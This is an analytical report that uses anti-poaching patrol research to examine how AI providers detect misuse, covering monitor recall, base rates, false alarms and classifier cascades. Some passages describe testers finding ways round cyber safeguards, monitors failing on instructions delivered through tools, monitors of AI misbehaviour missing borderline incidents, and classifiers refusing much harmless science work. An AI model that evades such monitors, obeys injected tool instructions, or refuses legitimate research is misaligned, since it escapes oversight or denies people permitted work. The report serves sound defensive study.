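# What anti-poaching patrols teach about detecting AI misuse by a small, determined minority

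## The two enforcement problems and how they compare

Anti-poaching patrols are teams of rangers who search national parks and other protected areas for illegal hunting. Companies that run AI systems ("providers") do comparable work when they search their traffic for misuse, meaning the use of a system for purposes the provider forbids because they harm others, such as fraud, cyberattacks and weapons work. In both jobs, a small staff searches a large area or volume of traffic for a few offenders who hide and adapt. Wildlife researchers have spent years trying to measure how much patrols find and whether poachers fear them. Providers have faced their problem at scale only since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and they publish little that would let outsiders answer the same questions about them.

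So the ranger research is worth borrowing, if it transfers. The comparison is this report's own inference. Nobody appears to have published it, and none of the researchers or companies named below has proposed it. Parts of it look sound and others look doubtful.

### How a ranger patrol works

Hundreds of thousands of rangers patrol every day, according to *Unlocking the Value of Ranger-Based Monitoring for Biodiversity Conservation* (Kuiper, Dancer and colleagues, 2025). WILDLABS, an online network for conservation technology, describes a team whose managers plan patrols by setting numeric targets, such as kilometres covered on foot per month, and picking places to cover, such as known trouble spots or good wildlife habitat. *Technology Makes Lighter Work of a Tough Job*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, describes how patrol leaders in Cambodia fill in electronic forms on tablets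 and data managers turn the forms into reports. Park managers then read the reports, set the next targets and add any intelligence they have.

Rangers on patrol sometimes meet a poacher, but more often they find traces, such as a camp, a carcass, spent cartridges, or a snare (a wire loop set to trap animals). Traces last for very different lengths of time. Dancer, Keane and colleagues (2022) point out in *Evidence of deterrence from patrol data* that a gunshot is detectable for a few seconds and a carcass for days or weeks. A snare can stay in the forest long after its owner has left. In the four parks in the study, rangers carried handheld GPS units and logged the time and place at the start and end of each patrol, at regular intervals in between, and whenever they saw wildlife or signs of illegal activity.

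The logs go into software, usually SMART (the Spatial Monitoring and Reporting Tool), which USAID's *Getting SMART About Combating Wildlife Trafficking* describes as free and open-source. Panthera's *SMART* lists what the wild-cat conservation group's scouts enter: where they went, arrests, snares removed, guns confiscated, and signs of key species. Mongabay's *Getting SMART about wildlife crime* (2016) describes how managers then draw maps and tables from the entries and move patrols towards the worst places. The records also show how patrols spend their time. WILDLABS reports that in one month of 2014, teams along an access road spent far more time staffing roadblocks and sitting at their guardpost than walking the forest looking for snares.

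If rangers catch someone, they can make an arrest, which may lead to a fine or a trial. Global Conservation's *Empowering Conservation Through Training and Technology* advises parks to compare encounters with arrests and convictions, and to inventory every confiscated item in case a court needs it. If rangers find only a snare or an empty camp, they remove or destroy it. Dancer and colleagues note that rangers rarely know who the offender was, so nobody is punished in these cases.

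Most of a park also goes unvisited in any given fortnight. Dancer and colleagues chose parks with relatively heavy patrolling, in tropical Africa and Southeast Asia, and assembled records of 7,082 patrols. In an average two weeks, rangers entered between 10% and 20% of the one-kilometre squares. Over six weeks they entered between 22% and 38%, so tripling the time only about doubled the area visited. Patrols tend to return to the same places, near their posts and where they expect trouble. Rangers can also miss snares in the squares they do enter.

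Kuiper and colleagues, who have worked with these systems in many countries, add that parks often collect the data with no clear plan for using it and without checking whether it is reliable enough for the purpose.

The word "poacher" covers people with little in common. Some are local hunters who set snares for meat to eat or sell nearby. They need wire and a knowledge of animal trails, and they are elsewhere when the snare closes. Others belong to armed groups that enter parks to shoot rhinos for their horns, which distant buyers pay a great deal for. The gunmen have to be present at the kill, so a patrol can in principle intercept them, but the people who pay them stay outside the park and can hire others. This split is a simplification, since some local hunters also work for syndicates, but it matters for any claim that patrols "deter poaching" because the two groups stand to gain and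 lose very different amounts.

### How a provider looks for misuse

OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, gives the fullest account of its procedure. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes an automated first pass that uses classifiers (models that score each request or reply for signs of misuse), larger reasoning models, blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. ChatGPT is also trained to refuse requests for help with violence.

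According to OpenAI's help page *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, the usual response to a detected problem is a warning or a blocked reply, with bans for egregious behaviour "in a very limited set of circumstances". When OpenAI's systems flag an account or conversation for review, trained staff read it alongside the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, pass the case up for closer study, or find a violation. A ban may extend to the same person's other accounts, and the user can appeal. OpenAI notifies the police when it sees an "imminent and credible risk" of harm to others.

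Organised misuse requires a different kind of work. Investigators have to group accounts that seem to belong together, because no single account reveals the operation. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two clusters of accounts. The users in both wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese and used VPNs to disguise their location, since OpenAI does not offer its models in China. One cluster produced comments that blamed data centres for high electricity bills and were written as if by ordinary Americans. Its operators also asked ChatGPT to polish their internal work reports, which set out their objectives and recommended backup accounts in case a social media platform detected them. OpenAI banned both clusters but could not establish which institution the operators of one of them worked for.

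Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* divides the same work into six steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen, and share. "Strengthen" means feeding what investigators learned back into the classifiers and policies, which is roughly what a park manager does with a SMART map. Detection can also begin outside the provider's own software. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodia-based group that the company began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp.

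In one case, OpenAI went through nearly the whole sequence, but the user still carried out an attack. In June 2025 its automated system flagged a ChatGPT account, human reviewers read it, and the company banned it. The reviewers also considered telling the police but decided that the account showed no credible and imminent planning. Eight months later, the account's owner killed five children and a teacher at Tumbler Ridge in Canada. The German broadcaster DW reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized for not alerting the police. In a letter to a Canadian minister, OpenAI vice president O’Leary (2026) disclosed that the killer had used a second account, which the company discovered only after the killer's name became public. She added that OpenAI would have referred the first account under its revised criteria.

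### How few accounts are involved

No provider publishes the base rate, the share of its users or requests that are actually involved in misuse. The available figures are counts, each of something slightly different.

The largest figures are Anthropic's totals of banned accounts. Anthropic reported banning 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025), 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), and 1.45 million in the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). For the first half of 2026, it reported 11.4 million, nearly eight times the previous total (Anthropic, July 2026).

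The 11.4 million bans include breaches of the terms of service and of the rules on which countries may use Claude, and Anthropic gives no breakdown. One person can also account for many bans, so the total is not a count of malicious users. The eightfold rise in six months seems to reflect a change in enforcement more than a change in the number of criminals. The appeals are loosely consistent with this, since Anthropic overturned about 3% of appealed bans in late 2025 and about 11% in early 2026.

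Counts of specific harms are far smaller. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. That is about one for every 2,600 of the 2.14 million accounts it banned for any reason in calendar 2025. The true number of cyber offenders must be higher, since the 832 were only the cases with enough detail to analyse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports just over 40 networks disrupted in about twenty months, and each network may include a handful of accounts or a great many.

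For violence, the closest thing to a rate comes from police referrals. In *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, Rijo (2026) objects, with some justification, that the company gave no earlier figure or number of users for comparison. O'Leary's letter mentions "hundreds of millions of users", which would put referrals at roughly one per million users a quarter, or fewer. That is a rate of referral, and it shifts whenever the company changes its criteria, as the company did at some point between the June 2025 ban and O'Leary's letter.

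Child sexual abuse material has the highest count of any single serious offence. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for such cases in the first half of 2026. Even if each report concerned a different person, they would involve fewer than one user in 1,500. Hash-matching produced 12,614 of the 15,079 reports that Anthropic made in the same period, but it cannot help in this way with most misuse because it relies on files that are already known.

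None of these series counts determined misusers, the ones who keep trying after a refusal or a ban, as a separate group. Ban totals include a great deal of trivial rule-breaking, while published case studies tend to cover unusual cases. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents its cases as the most notable and novel ones and warns that they "aren't typical misuse". All of these sources cover only misuse that somebody noticed. Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, a scheme for judging how likely malicious use is, make the general point that observations of behaviour designed to be secret suffer from selection effects. The estimate that well under one user in a thousand engages in serious misuse is only a reasonable guess.

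### When an offence pays

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that offenders weigh gains against risks much as people do in other decisions. In its simplest form, his condition is that an offence pays when

(1 − p)R > pF

where p is the chance of being caught, R the reward and F the penalty. The left side is what the offender expects to gain, the right side what he expects to lose. Suppose p is 5% and R is $1,000. The expected gain is 0.95 × $1,000, or $950. To outweigh it, 0.05 × F must be more than $950, so F must exceed $19,000. If the chance of being caught doubles to 10%, a penalty just above $9,000 is enough. If it falls to 1%, the penalty has to exceed $99,000.

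Solving the same condition for p shows that the probability of capture must exceed R/(R + F). This threshold differs between the two kinds of poacher. A snared antelope brings in little, and a fine or a prison sentence could ruin a household, so a modest risk might be enough to deter the local hunter. A rhino horn brings in so much that the same risk may not deter the syndicate, particularly as the hired gunman bears the penalty and the organiser keeps most of the reward. But the local hunter's p may be tiny. If rangers found one snare in five and traced one found snare in fifty to its owner (invented numbers), p would be 0.4%, and F would have to be about 250 times R to deter him. Field data are needed to tell whether his lower threshold outweighs his small chance of being caught.

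Finding a snare also takes away the catch, which lowers R even when nobody gets arrested. Dehorning, in which rangers cut off a rhino's horn before poachers can take it, lowers R too.

The formula leaves a lot out. It assumes that the offender knows p, cares only about expected money, and forfeits the reward if caught. It also treats p as the same for everyone, but an offender who can choose where to strike will look for a place where p is low. Security games are mathematical models of that choice.

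### The counterparts, and three places where they may fail

| In a park | At a provider | Where the pair strains |
|---|---|---|
| The park | The provider's traffic | Software can read all the traffic |
| A snare | A harmful request | A snare has hardly any innocent use |
| Removing a snare | Refusing a request | The user can rephrase within seconds |
| An hour of patrol | An hour of a reviewer's time | The reviewer starts from a flag |
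| An arrest | A ban | A ban removes an account, not a person |
| The local hunter | The casual or curious rule-breaker | The hunter may depend on the meat |
| The rhino syndicate | The determined misuser | Some determined misusers work alone |

Coverage is the most obvious difference. Rangers in the parks that Dancer and colleagues studied left at least four-fifths of the ground unvisited in a typical fortnight, whereas a provider can run a classifier over every message. That ought to make some ranger findings about search irrelevant. But somebody still has to read what the classifier flags, and reviewer hours are limited. The classifier also covers only the provider's own systems. According to OpenAI's report on the two Chinese clusters, China's covert online operations emphasise open-weight models, which anyone can download and run where the maker cannot monitor them.

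A request is also weaker evidence than a snare. Rangers who find a wire loop on a game trail inside a national park know that someone has broken the law. Staff who read a question about a software flaw don't know whether anyone has, because people who defend computers ask the same questions as people who attack them. Sometimes the same person does both. One of the extortionists in Anthropic's September 2026 report claimed to have collected $2,000 and $5,000 in legitimate rewards for reporting security flaws, from two of the companies he was extorting. A request is still the better clue in one respect, because it comes from an account whose history reviewers can read, while a snare doesn't show who set it.

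That advantage shrinks if the account is easy to replace. The Tumbler Ridge killer had a second account. Members of the extortion ring stole access keys to AI services from a victim's software suppliers and used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, so they didn't need to open accounts of their own. In Becker's terms, F is very small when such a user is banned. If a new account costs $20 in money and trouble and the misuse is worth $1,000, bans alone will deter the user only if the chance of being caught before the reward comes in exceeds 98%. A curious user who gets $5 worth of amusement from breaking the rules, and who would pay $240 to keep an account with years of work in it, should stop once that chance passes about 2%.

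## How much of what is there a search finds

An offender's risk of capture depends first on whether anyone finds the offence. The detection probability is the chance that a given search finds an offence that is there. Researchers can't calculate it from patrol logs, which record only what rangers found. Instead, they estimate it by hiding a known number of fake snares, sending people out to search, and measuring the share they find.

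### Planted snares in Cambodia and South Africa

The earliest of three such experiments took a week in October 2011, in Keo Seima Wildlife Sanctuary in eastern Cambodia (O'Kelly, Rowcliffe and colleagues, 2018, *Experimental estimation of snare detectability for robust threat monitoring*). Seven teams of three set loops of plastic string, with no trigger, in 22 plots of one square kilometre. Each team had an experienced leader and two villagers, preferably people who had hunted with snares. They hid some loops singly in undergrowth and hung others in lines along low brushwood fences. Counting each line as one snare, they set 115. Two teams that had not set the snares in a plot then searched it separately, each walking about two kilometres by whatever route they thought best, and left everything they found in place.

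Teams found 21 of the 115 (18%) on the first pass, 25 (22%) on the second, and 35 (30%) on at least one of the two. They found 26% per search in dense evergreen forest and 15% in the more open mixed forest. The researchers had expected the reverse, and suggest that difficult terrain limits the people setting snares and the people searching for them to the same few paths.

Longer searches find more snares. *Experimentally assessing the effect of search effort on snare detectability* (Ibbett, Milner-Gulland and Beale, 2020) describes a 2017 experiment in the same sanctuary with 886 string snares. Local guides set up to 15 of them in each square of 500 by 500 metres. Teams then searched every square three times, for anything from 15 to 90 minutes. According to the fitted curve, a 15-minute search finds about 8% of the snares, an hour finds 20% (with a 95% interval of 15% to 25%), and 90 minutes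 finds 30%.

So six times the effort brings less than four times the finds. Most of the drop in yield per minute comes early in the search. The yield is low throughout, and it hardly changes between 60 and 90 minutes. The sanctuary covers 2,927 square kilometres, so searching every such square once for 90 minutes would take one team about 17,500 hours, not counting the walk between squares, and would miss about 70% of the snares.

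Detection depended more on who searched than on the season or the vegetation. Three people made over 40% of the finds, and the best searchers were disproportionately professional monitoring staff. The guides, who were paid by the day, had less reason to try hard. Tiredness may also have mattered. The raw detection rate was 21% in the first search of a square, 16% in the second and 24% in the third, and the second search usually fell in the afternoon, when temperatures often passed 33°C.

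The third experiment came closest to routine enforcement, because nobody told the rangers about it. In April 2019, researchers finished hiding 166 disarmed wire snares at random points in a fenced 4.15-square-kilometre strip of savannah at Olifants West Nature Reserve in South Africa. The rangers already earned a small bonus for each snare they reported. The first report of a planted snare came after 77 days, although the rangers had recorded only seven patrols by then. After about 200 days, rangers and volunteers together had reported 39 of the 166 snares, or 23%.

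The researchers also compared ways of searching. They counted a snare as within reach if the searchers' GPS track passed within 10 metres of it. On ordinary patrols, rangers found five of the 26 snares within reach (19%). They found 15% when sent to a spot with many snares and 27% when outside observers joined them, but the numbers were too small to show a clear difference from 19%. Searchers who walked parallel lines 10 to 20 metres apart found 14 of 31 (45%).

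That last figure is less useful to a park manager than it looks, because volunteers walked the lines. They knew about the fake snares, had been told how to look for them, and had come to the reserve for the experience, while the rangers were doing a routine job. The volunteers covered ground at about the same pace as the rangers, so extra time doesn't explain the gap, but either the method or the motivation could.

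The 19% from Olifants West and the 20% from Cambodia also measure different things. The Cambodian figure covers snares anywhere in a square, while the South African figure covers only those that the patrol came near. The 20 ordinary patrols with GPS records found five of the 166 snares, or 3%. They came within reach of at most 16% of the snares and noticed about a fifth of those.

### Why repeated searches disappoint

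If one search finds a snare with probability p, it misses with probability 1 − p. If n searches are independent of one another, all of them miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the share found at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each search has a 20% chance of finding any given snare, two searches should find 36% of the snares, three should find 49%, and ten should find 89%. By that calculation, a park could make up for poor searches by repeating them.

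Ibbett and colleagues use the formula to compare sending one team to a square with sending several. They say it requires the teams to search independently, not follow one another's traces, leave the snares in place, and all have the same chance of finding them. They add that few of these conditions hold in practice.

O'Kelly and colleagues' counts show how much this matters. If the two passes had been independent, the second team would have found the first team's 21 snares at the same rate as all the others, 25 in 115, giving 4.6 shared finds. They actually shared 11. Differences in forest type and snare type explain little of the gap. Calculating the expected overlap separately for single snares and snare lines in each type of forest, then adding the results, raises it only to 4.8. Whatever made some snares easier to find must therefore vary within those groups. Closeness to a trail is a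 good candidate, since the GPS tracks show that the teams' routes tended to coincide on trails.

Ibbett and colleagues' larger experiment has the same pattern. The second column below shows the results of three searches under the formula's assumptions, with a 20% chance of finding each snare per search. In the third column, half the snares are easy to find, with a 35% chance per search, and half are hard, with a 5% chance. Those two rates are invented, but they also average 20%.

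| Snares found by | Every snare at 20% | Half at 35%, half at 5% | Ibbett and colleagues' result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No team | 51% | 57% | 58% |
| One team | 38% | 29% | 26% |
| Two teams | 10% | 12% | 13% |
| All three teams | 1% | 2% | 3% |

The mixture of easy and hard snares comes much closer to the real result. With the mixture, finding 90% of the snares takes 32 searches, compared with 11 under the simple formula, because nearly all the snares left after the first few searches are hard to find.

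In the 2017 experiment, a team had a 17% chance of finding a snare that nobody had found before, 33% if one earlier team had found it, and 54% if two had. The snares found before may have been easier to find, or earlier searchers may have left footprints and cut branches that led the next team to them, as Ibbett and colleagues suggest. O'Kelly and colleagues think their teams were unlikely to have tracked each other, since villagers use that forest heavily and leave trails everywhere, but they can't rule it out. Differences in search time between squares may also explain some of the pattern. All three violate the formula's assumptions, but only the easy-snare explanation would fully apply to real patrols, because they remove the snares they find.

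### Estimating a hidden total from the overlap

Ecologists often estimate how many animals live somewhere by catching them twice and seeing how many turn up both times. The same reasoning should work for snares. The second Cambodian team found 11 of the 21 snares that the first team had found, which suggests that it finds 52% of what is there. It found 25 in all, so the total should be 25 divided by 0.52. In one step:

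21 × 25 / 11 ≈ 48

The teams found 35 of the 115 snares, so 80 remained. Somebody who had only the search results would conclude that there were 48 snares and that 13 remained.

O'Kelly and colleagues reported the counts but did not make that calculation themselves. They fitted two more elaborate models. One uses the overlap between teams and estimated 2 snares per plot, or 44 in all. The other uses only how the counts vary between plots and visits, and estimated 3.4 per plot, or about 75. The true figure was 5.2 per plot. The researchers had expected the overlap model to do better because it uses more information, but it did worse, and its small standard error (0.43 per plot) made the wrong answer look precise. The other model's standard error was 1.72, large enough that the true figure fell well within its range. O'Kelly and colleagues stress that the sample was small and the modelling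 exploratory.

The estimated total comes out too low when two searches favour the same easy targets, because they overlap too much, and too high when they favour different ones. A provider could try this calculation on accounts flagged by two separate methods. If both methods read the same text for the same warning signs, the estimate is better treated as a minimum.

### Planted tests of AI monitors

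A provider can do the equivalent of hiding snares by running known misuse past its monitors and measuring the share they catch, which engineers call "recall". OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for a family of models released in July, reports recall for the system that detects biological and cyber misuse. A fast classifier picks out messages on either subject, then a slower reasoning model assesses the reply and blocks it if it is dangerous enough.

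| | Caught from the prompt | Caught from the reply | Overall | Overall, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% | 98.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% | 94.9% |

These rates are several times higher than any ranger team's. The last column, which is not OpenAI's, combines the prompt and reply rates using the formula for two independent searches for the same offence. OpenAI doesn't define the rows, but each overall figure is higher than both the prompt and reply figures, which suggests that a case counts as caught if the monitor flags either one.

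On that reading, the cybersecurity monitor has the same problem as the rangers. Its misses are concentrated in particular cases, and a second look by the same system mostly misses them again. Checking the reply catches 79.8% of all cases, but only about 23% of those the monitor missed when it checked the prompt. Checking both catches less than one percentage point more than checking the reply alone. The second check helps more in biology, where it catches about 58% of the cases the first missed.

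Comparing the 80.6% with the rangers' 20% would also overstate the software's advantage because it ignores false positives. A monitor can reach any recall if it flags enough innocent people, and OpenAI gives no false positive rate with these figures. When a ranger picks up a wire loop, it is very rarely a false positive.

### Who wrote the test, and from what

The value of a planted test depends on whether the planted cases resemble the real ones that nobody has found. OpenAI built its test set from three sources: borderline or plausibly high-risk conversations from real traffic, conversations its investigators wanted to be sure the system would catch, and synthetic examples of behaviour it had not observed in traffic. Specialists in biology and cybersecurity checked them. OpenAI doesn't say how many cases came from each source.

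Somebody has already found every case that investigators supply. These cases can fairly test whether the monitor would catch the same thing again, but we can learn little from them about misuse that has never been found. In Ibbett and colleagues' study, detection was 17% for snares that no team had found yet, but it would have been 54% if measured only on snares that two teams had already found.

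Synthetic cases have a different weakness. The people who write them and the people who build the monitor share ideas about what misuse looks like. O'Kelly and colleagues raise the same worry about their own teams, who had very similar ideas about where to set snares and where to look for them. The snare-setters also weren't trying to feed a family or stay out of prison. Some of Ibbett and colleagues' guides put snares in poor spots because they had a required number to set, and spread them out more than a hunter would. Similarly, a staff member who writes a fake request for help with a cyberattack doesn't need the attack to work.

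Recall on the average malicious request could be higher than 80.6%, because OpenAI chose its cases to be challenging, and blatant requests should be easier to catch than borderline ones. But the average malicious request probably comes from someone who isn't trying very hard, so the hard cases are the relevant ones for determined misusers.

Some published results bear on how much the choice of cases matters, though most concern whether the model itself refuses, which is a separate safeguard from the monitor. In the GPT-5.6 card, all six models tested on cybersecurity scored lower on cases from real traffic than on synthetic ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest, scored 0.981 on the real cases and 0.998 on the synthetic ones, so its shortfall from a perfect score was more than nine times as large on the real cases. OpenAI may have picked harder examples from traffic, which could explain some of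 the difference.

GPT-5.6 Sol did far worse on adversarial prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the model a score of 0.943 for safe replies to severe biology requests. It refused 10.3% of a second set of severe biology prompts, which attacker models had written to get past earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI notes that a low score is expected on prompts chosen this way and doesn't measure how the model handles ordinary traffic. That seems right, and the same caution applies to the 0.943. GPT-6 Astra refused 98.2% of the second set, half of which came from an attacker whose prompts OpenAI had not used in training.

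Tests by outsiders tend to give less reassuring results. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested the models on its own set of biology requests with their safeguards on. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66.2% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, and GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9%. The 66.2% isn't safely comparable with the monitor's 94.8%, because SecureBio counted refusals while OpenAI counted flags, and the two organisations may disagree about which requests are dangerous. Even so, a reader who saw only one of those figures would get a very different impression of GPT-5.6 from a reader who saw only the other.

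The UK's AI Security Institute went further and looked for general ways around GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards. It found some in every round of testing, often within hours. Its testers had inside information that a real attacker would lack. OpenAI worked to close each gap they reported, but the institute expected to find more. Four private firms that tested GPT-6 Astra in a similar way found nothing that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious gap.

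Monitors that watch for misbehaviour by the AI itself, rather than its users, have shown a similar drop on less obvious cases. The blogger thezvi notes in *GPT 5.5* that the score of one OpenAI monitor fell to 69% when the test widened to 63 borderline incidents, and worries that the company is finding misbehaviour only where it is easy to look.

Academic tests have the advantage that anyone can inspect the cases. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) assembles about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work and tests 17 monitor configurations on them. One part of the set contains tasks whose harm becomes clear only when a user's requests are read together. Most monitors caught between 78% and 96% of these tasks while flagging no more than 10% of the harmless transcripts.

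The high scores did not always carry over to a different threat. One monitor that did very well on those tasks performed close to chance when the harmful instruction reached the agent through a tool, such as an email it had opened, instead of from the user. Monitors also often flagged too early. Pramod and colleagues checked whether the first flag fell between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the harm, and for the multi-request tasks it did in only 14% to 50% of cases. Nearly all the other catches came before the agent had done anything harmful, so in practice a monitor would often have interrupted the user over a preparatory step.

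A single AI model wrote all the agents' replies in those transcripts and simulated the tools they used. Pramod and colleagues acknowledge that their results therefore probably overestimate safety in the real world, and that a good score "does not say anything about the robustness to an intentional adversary".

### Whether persistence gives misusers away

A provider might respond that it doesn't need to catch every request, because serious misuse takes many of them. OpenAI, for example, worries less about one reply on biological weapons slipping past one layer of defence, because it hypothesizes that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help over several steps.

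The repeated-search formula applies only if the monitor has an independent chance of catching each request. If that chance is 80.6%, a user who sends three harmful requests has a 0.194³, or about 0.7%, chance of getting all three through. But if the monitor always catches four-fifths of the *kinds* of request and always misses the rest, a user who has found a kind it misses can send any number without being caught. The truth must lie somewhere between these two cases, and the cybersecurity figures above suggest that it is some way from full independence.

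Running the same classifier twice on a message adds less than sending out a second ranger team, because the classifier will usually give much the same score, while the second team has different people and may take a different path. To find many more cases, a second search has to miss different ones from the first. OpenAI's account-level checks attempt this by looking for patterns across a user's activity, but OpenAI gives no recall figure for them.

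The published scores also leave out what happens after a flag. In the Tumbler Ridge case, human reviewers made the decision that mattered after the flag. To measure the whole process, a provider would have to plant realistic accounts, ideally written by outsiders, in live traffic without telling the reviewers, and count how many led to the right action. No provider appears to have published such a test. Keeping it secret would be hard. At Olifants West, the rangers eventually found out about the planted snares, possibly from a volunteer who had joined one of the searches. Patrol effort rose a little around that time, perhaps because of the bonus, but nobody found a snare for the next two weeks.

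## Rare offenders, false alarms and the cost to everyone else

A provider that scans all its traffic still needs staff to review the flags, because most of the people flagged will be innocent unless the software is extraordinarily accurate.

### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose a provider has 10 million users, of whom 1 in 10,000, or 1,000 people, are misusers. Its classifier catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else. On these invented figures, the classifier flags 950 misusers and 49,995 legitimate users. Its precision, the share of flagged cases that are really misuse, is 950 out of 50,945, or just under 2%. In general,

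precision = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

where b is the base rate, d the share of misusers that the classifier catches, and f the false positive rate.

The classifier correctly clears about 99.5% of innocent users but still raises 53 false alarms for every true one, because there are 9,999 innocent users for every misuser. Catching more misusers would hardly help, since even if the classifier caught all 1,000, only about 2% of its flags would be correct. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.05% would raise that share to 16%. For half the flags to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only about 1 in 10,500 innocent users.

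The base rate matters just as much. If 1 in 1,000 users misused the system, precision would be 16%, and if 1 in a million did, it would be 0.02%. Without a published base rate, outsiders can't calculate a classifier's precision even if they know how accurate it is.

Reviewing the 50,945 flagged accounts at ten minutes each takes nearly 8,500 hours. If that many are flagged every month, the provider needs about 53 full-time reviewers, and only one in 54 of the accounts they open belongs to a misuser. A reviewer who has just dismissed fifty harmless cases may well dismiss the next one too quickly.

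### What a second look gains and loses

A provider can put flagged accounts through a slower, more careful check before any person reads them. If that check sends 90% of the misusers among them to human reviewers, the gain depends on how many false alarms it filters out.

| Rule | Misusers caught, of 1,000 | Legitimate users flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 950 | 49,995 | 1.9% |
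| Second check clears 98% of false alarms | 855 | 1,000 | 46% |
| Second check clears 80% of false alarms | 855 | 9,999 | 8% |

Either way, the provider now misses 145 misusers instead of 50. In return, if the second check clears 98% of the false alarms, two people can do the reading instead of 53. The 80% figure is closer to what happens when both checks make the same mistakes. A chemist's question that set off one classifier will probably set off another trained on the same examples.

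Anthropic has built a cascade of this kind to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear probe, a calculation on the model's internal activity that takes very little compute, which scores every exchange while the model is writing. In a month of live traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier. The combined score led to a refusal in only 0.05% of all queries, so the second stage cleared more than 99% of the exchanges it received. The pairing works partly because the probe and the larger classifier make different mistakes. On attempted jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around the safeguards), their scores agreed less than those of two ordinary classifiers.

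Looking at a whole account can also help, because classifiers score each request separately. If the invented 0.5% false-alarm rate applied to each request, and every user sent 100 requests, 39% of legitimate users would set off at least one alarm by chance. Only about 1 in 6,300 would set off five or more, so the provider could wait for five alarms before flagging an account. If each harmful request has an independent 80% chance of raising an alarm, that rule catches 99% of misusers who send ten harmful requests. It catches only about 19% of those who send four, because they reach five alarms only if at least one of their innocent requests also raises an alarm.

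But false alarms aren't random. Suppose 1 in 1,000 legitimate users works in network security and sets off a false alarm with a tenth of her requests. Nearly all of those 10,000 people will reach five alarms within 100 requests, and they will outnumber the misusers by about ten to one.

### Why a request seldom proves intent

The security workers get flagged so often because their requests, unlike a snare, have both lawful and criminal uses. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two medical examples. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A user who asks about such work could be a researcher or somebody posing as one, which Anthropic notes sophisticated attackers know how to do.

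Reviewers therefore have to infer intent from context, which often isn't enough. The only difference between a criminal and a penetration tester, whom a company pays to break into its network, may be a contract that the provider can't see.

Rangers meet the same difficulty with camera traps, which take a photograph when something moves in front of them. Mongabay's *Camera traps yield surprises in West Africa’s largest protected area* (2019) reports that people or their livestock triggered the cameras there 427 times. Of those triggers, 11% showed poaching, 38% grazing livestock and 21% people gathering resources. An 11% share is far higher than 1 in 10,000, but a ranger who treated every such picture as a sign of poaching would still be wrong eight times out of nine.

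### The false alarm rates that providers publish

The 0.05% refusal rate reported by Cunningham and colleagues counts every refusal, justified or not, so the false positive rate can be no higher than that. They compare it with 0.38% for the first published version of the system. Testing found no sign that the drop came from weaker protection. Outside testers found one serious gap in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for an earlier version.

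However, an average over all traffic doesn't show which users are refused most often. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam for AI models, and 26.05% of those in GPQA, a much harder set. A professional chemist could have run into problems every day with a safeguard that a casual user asking about chemistry might never have noticed. Larger classifiers made fewer such mistakes.

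Models also differ in how often they refuse harmless work. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested whether models would engage with toxic and benign biological sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 82.8% of the toxins and 37.6% of the benign sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76.4% of the toxins but only 6.6% of the benign sequences. Even at that rate, if 1 sequence in 10,000 were a toxin, Opus 4.8 would refuse more than 860 harmless sequences for each toxin it refused.

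Anthropic chose much broader safeguards for Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. When a classifier fires, a less capable Claude model answers instead (a "fallback"). According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), fewer than 5% of sessions had a fallback, but that figure isn't comparable with 0.05% because a session can contain many queries. Specialists had a very different experience from the average user. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks on about 8% of its tasks, most of them science questions, while another tester, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly all its biology and cybersecurity questions.

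Anthropic has since narrowed both sets of safeguards. In August it reported that retraining the biology classifier had cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. If the update let through only harmless requests, as Anthropic intended, at least 85% of the earlier fallbacks were false alarms. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reported about 60% fewer interventions per session by the cyber safeguards in Claude Code, its programming tool. Part of that drop reflects a rule change that lets the model look for software vulnerabilities, so the classifier didn't necessarily get much better at telling attackers from defenders.

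Appeals give a rough idea of how many bans are mistaken. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 398,000 appeals against the 11.4 million bans of early 2026, of which 42,000 succeeded. Taken at face value, these figures mean that at least 0.4% of the bans were mistakes. If the bans that nobody appealed were wrong as often as the others, about 1.2 million bans would be mistaken. The true number could be almost anywhere in between, because people who run throwaway accounts may not bother to appeal, but innocent users may also switch to another provider instead of appealing.

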